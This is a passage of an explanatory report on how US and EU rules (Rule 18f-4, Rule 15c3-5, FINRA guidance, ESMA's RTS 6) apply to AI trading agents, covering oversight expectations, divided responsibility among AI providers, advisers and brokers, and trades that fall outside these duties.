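Funds whose derivatives exposure is at most 10% of their net assets are exempt from the VaR limit and the weekly tests if they have written procedures for managing the risk. The $15m swap exceeds this threshold. But the rule lets funds multiply an option's exposure by its delta, which can make a risky position look small. If the fund sells puts on 200,000 shares at $100 with a delta of 0.5, the exposure is $10m, or 10% of net assets. The fund is exempt, but its loss in Scenario A rises from 17.5% to 24.7%.

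After the crash, the fund would already have lost the money, the delta would be close to 1, and the exposure would be above 10%. If the exposure stayed above 10% for more than five business days, the adviser would have to tell the fund's board whether it planned to cut the exposure or start the full programme of tests.

### What US regulators have said about agents

FINRA has no special rules for trading agents. *GenAI*, another chapter of FINRA's 2026 report, states that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, when a person should oversee it, and how to record and restrict its actions. In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, listed "trade execution agents" in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* among the types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. Ruppert added that the post created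 no new requirements.

FINRA's latest suggestions, in its 2027 oversight report published on 7 December, are more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), they include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A quarter of brokers now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

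FINRA's suggested ban on access to trading systems was probably meant for the agents that brokers run for their own work. Taken literally, it would also end the services that let customers' agents place orders. FINRA's suggestions are not binding, but a broker that lets agents trade should expect to explain why its safeguards are good enough.

The SEC has been cautious about writing new rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) recalls that in the 1990s the agency first handled electronic trading systems through no-action letters and later wrote a flexible framework. In a no-action letter, SEC staff tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement. According to *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Atkins doesn't think AI needs an entirely new regime. New rules might address when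 trading software makes its provider a broker.

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House sent Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses another company's agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits, and whether it had assessed the risk of prompt injection. Another concern was herding, in which many agents with similar training make the same trades at once, a pattern that no check on a single portfolio would detect.

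The letter urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025. The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. Two weeks later, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response, and there has been no sign of one since.

### Who is responsible when several firms are involved?

Suppose a US company supplies a language model, an adviser in Paris uses it to manage a client's account, and a broker in Frankfurt sends the orders. Under ESMA's interpretation, the adviser is fully responsible for the algorithms it uses, even if it bought them. The broker is also responsible, because a firm that executes orders from someone else's algorithm is trading algorithmically. The US company isn't authorised as an investment firm in the EU, so it has no duties under RTS 6.

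A contract that divides the work between these firms can't transfer the legal responsibility. ESMA also wants a firm to be able to suspend an outside algorithm without the provider's consent, so a contract that let only the AI company switch it off would not meet ESMA's expectations.

The broker has more responsibility if it gives clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to an exchange through the broker's systems. The broker must run its own checks on those orders, separate from any the client runs. If the client isn't an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

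In the US, the broker with the exchange connection is responsible for stopping erroneous orders, and the fund and its adviser are responsible for the investment limits and any tests under Rule 18f-4. The AI developer's responsibility is unclear, which is why the lawmakers asked about it. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood classifies agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and tells customers in its disclosures that they assume all the risk of their agents' trades.

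Such a disclaimer can't remove a duty under Rule 15c3-5, since that duty doesn't depend on who wrote the order. But the rule gives the customer little protection from a bad investment. If an agent puts a retiree's savings into one technology share, the order can still pass the rule's checks if its price and size are normal and the account has enough cash to pay for it.

### Which lists fall outside these duties?

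Some AI-generated lists avoid one or more of the duties altogether:

- **Advice that a person carries out by hand.** If a model only suggests an investment and a trader decides every detail of the order, the blocks in RTS 6 don't apply. The US market access rule still covers the order once it reaches a broker with a connection to the exchange.
- **Trades in other markets.** Rule 15c3-5 covers securities on exchanges and alternative trading systems. Futures have their own regulator and rules, and some cryptocurrencies are not securities. The lawmakers' letter notes that agents may soon trade both.
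- **Private funds.** Hedge funds are not subject to Rule 18f-4, as the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel explains. Their brokers still have to check their orders, but the rule doesn't require the funds to run stress tests.
- **Funds without derivatives.** A registered fund that holds only ordinary shares, bonds and cash has no reason to rely on Rule 18f-4, however much it could lose.

The original example list belongs in the last group, because it sells Treasuries to buy technology shares and involves no derivatives. If the fund were a US mutual fund, neither SEC rule would require anyone to calculate its loss in Scenario A. The broker would confirm that the price and size were reasonable and that the fund could pay. The list would fail only because the manager and client chose to include a 25% limit on stress losses in the fund's mandate.
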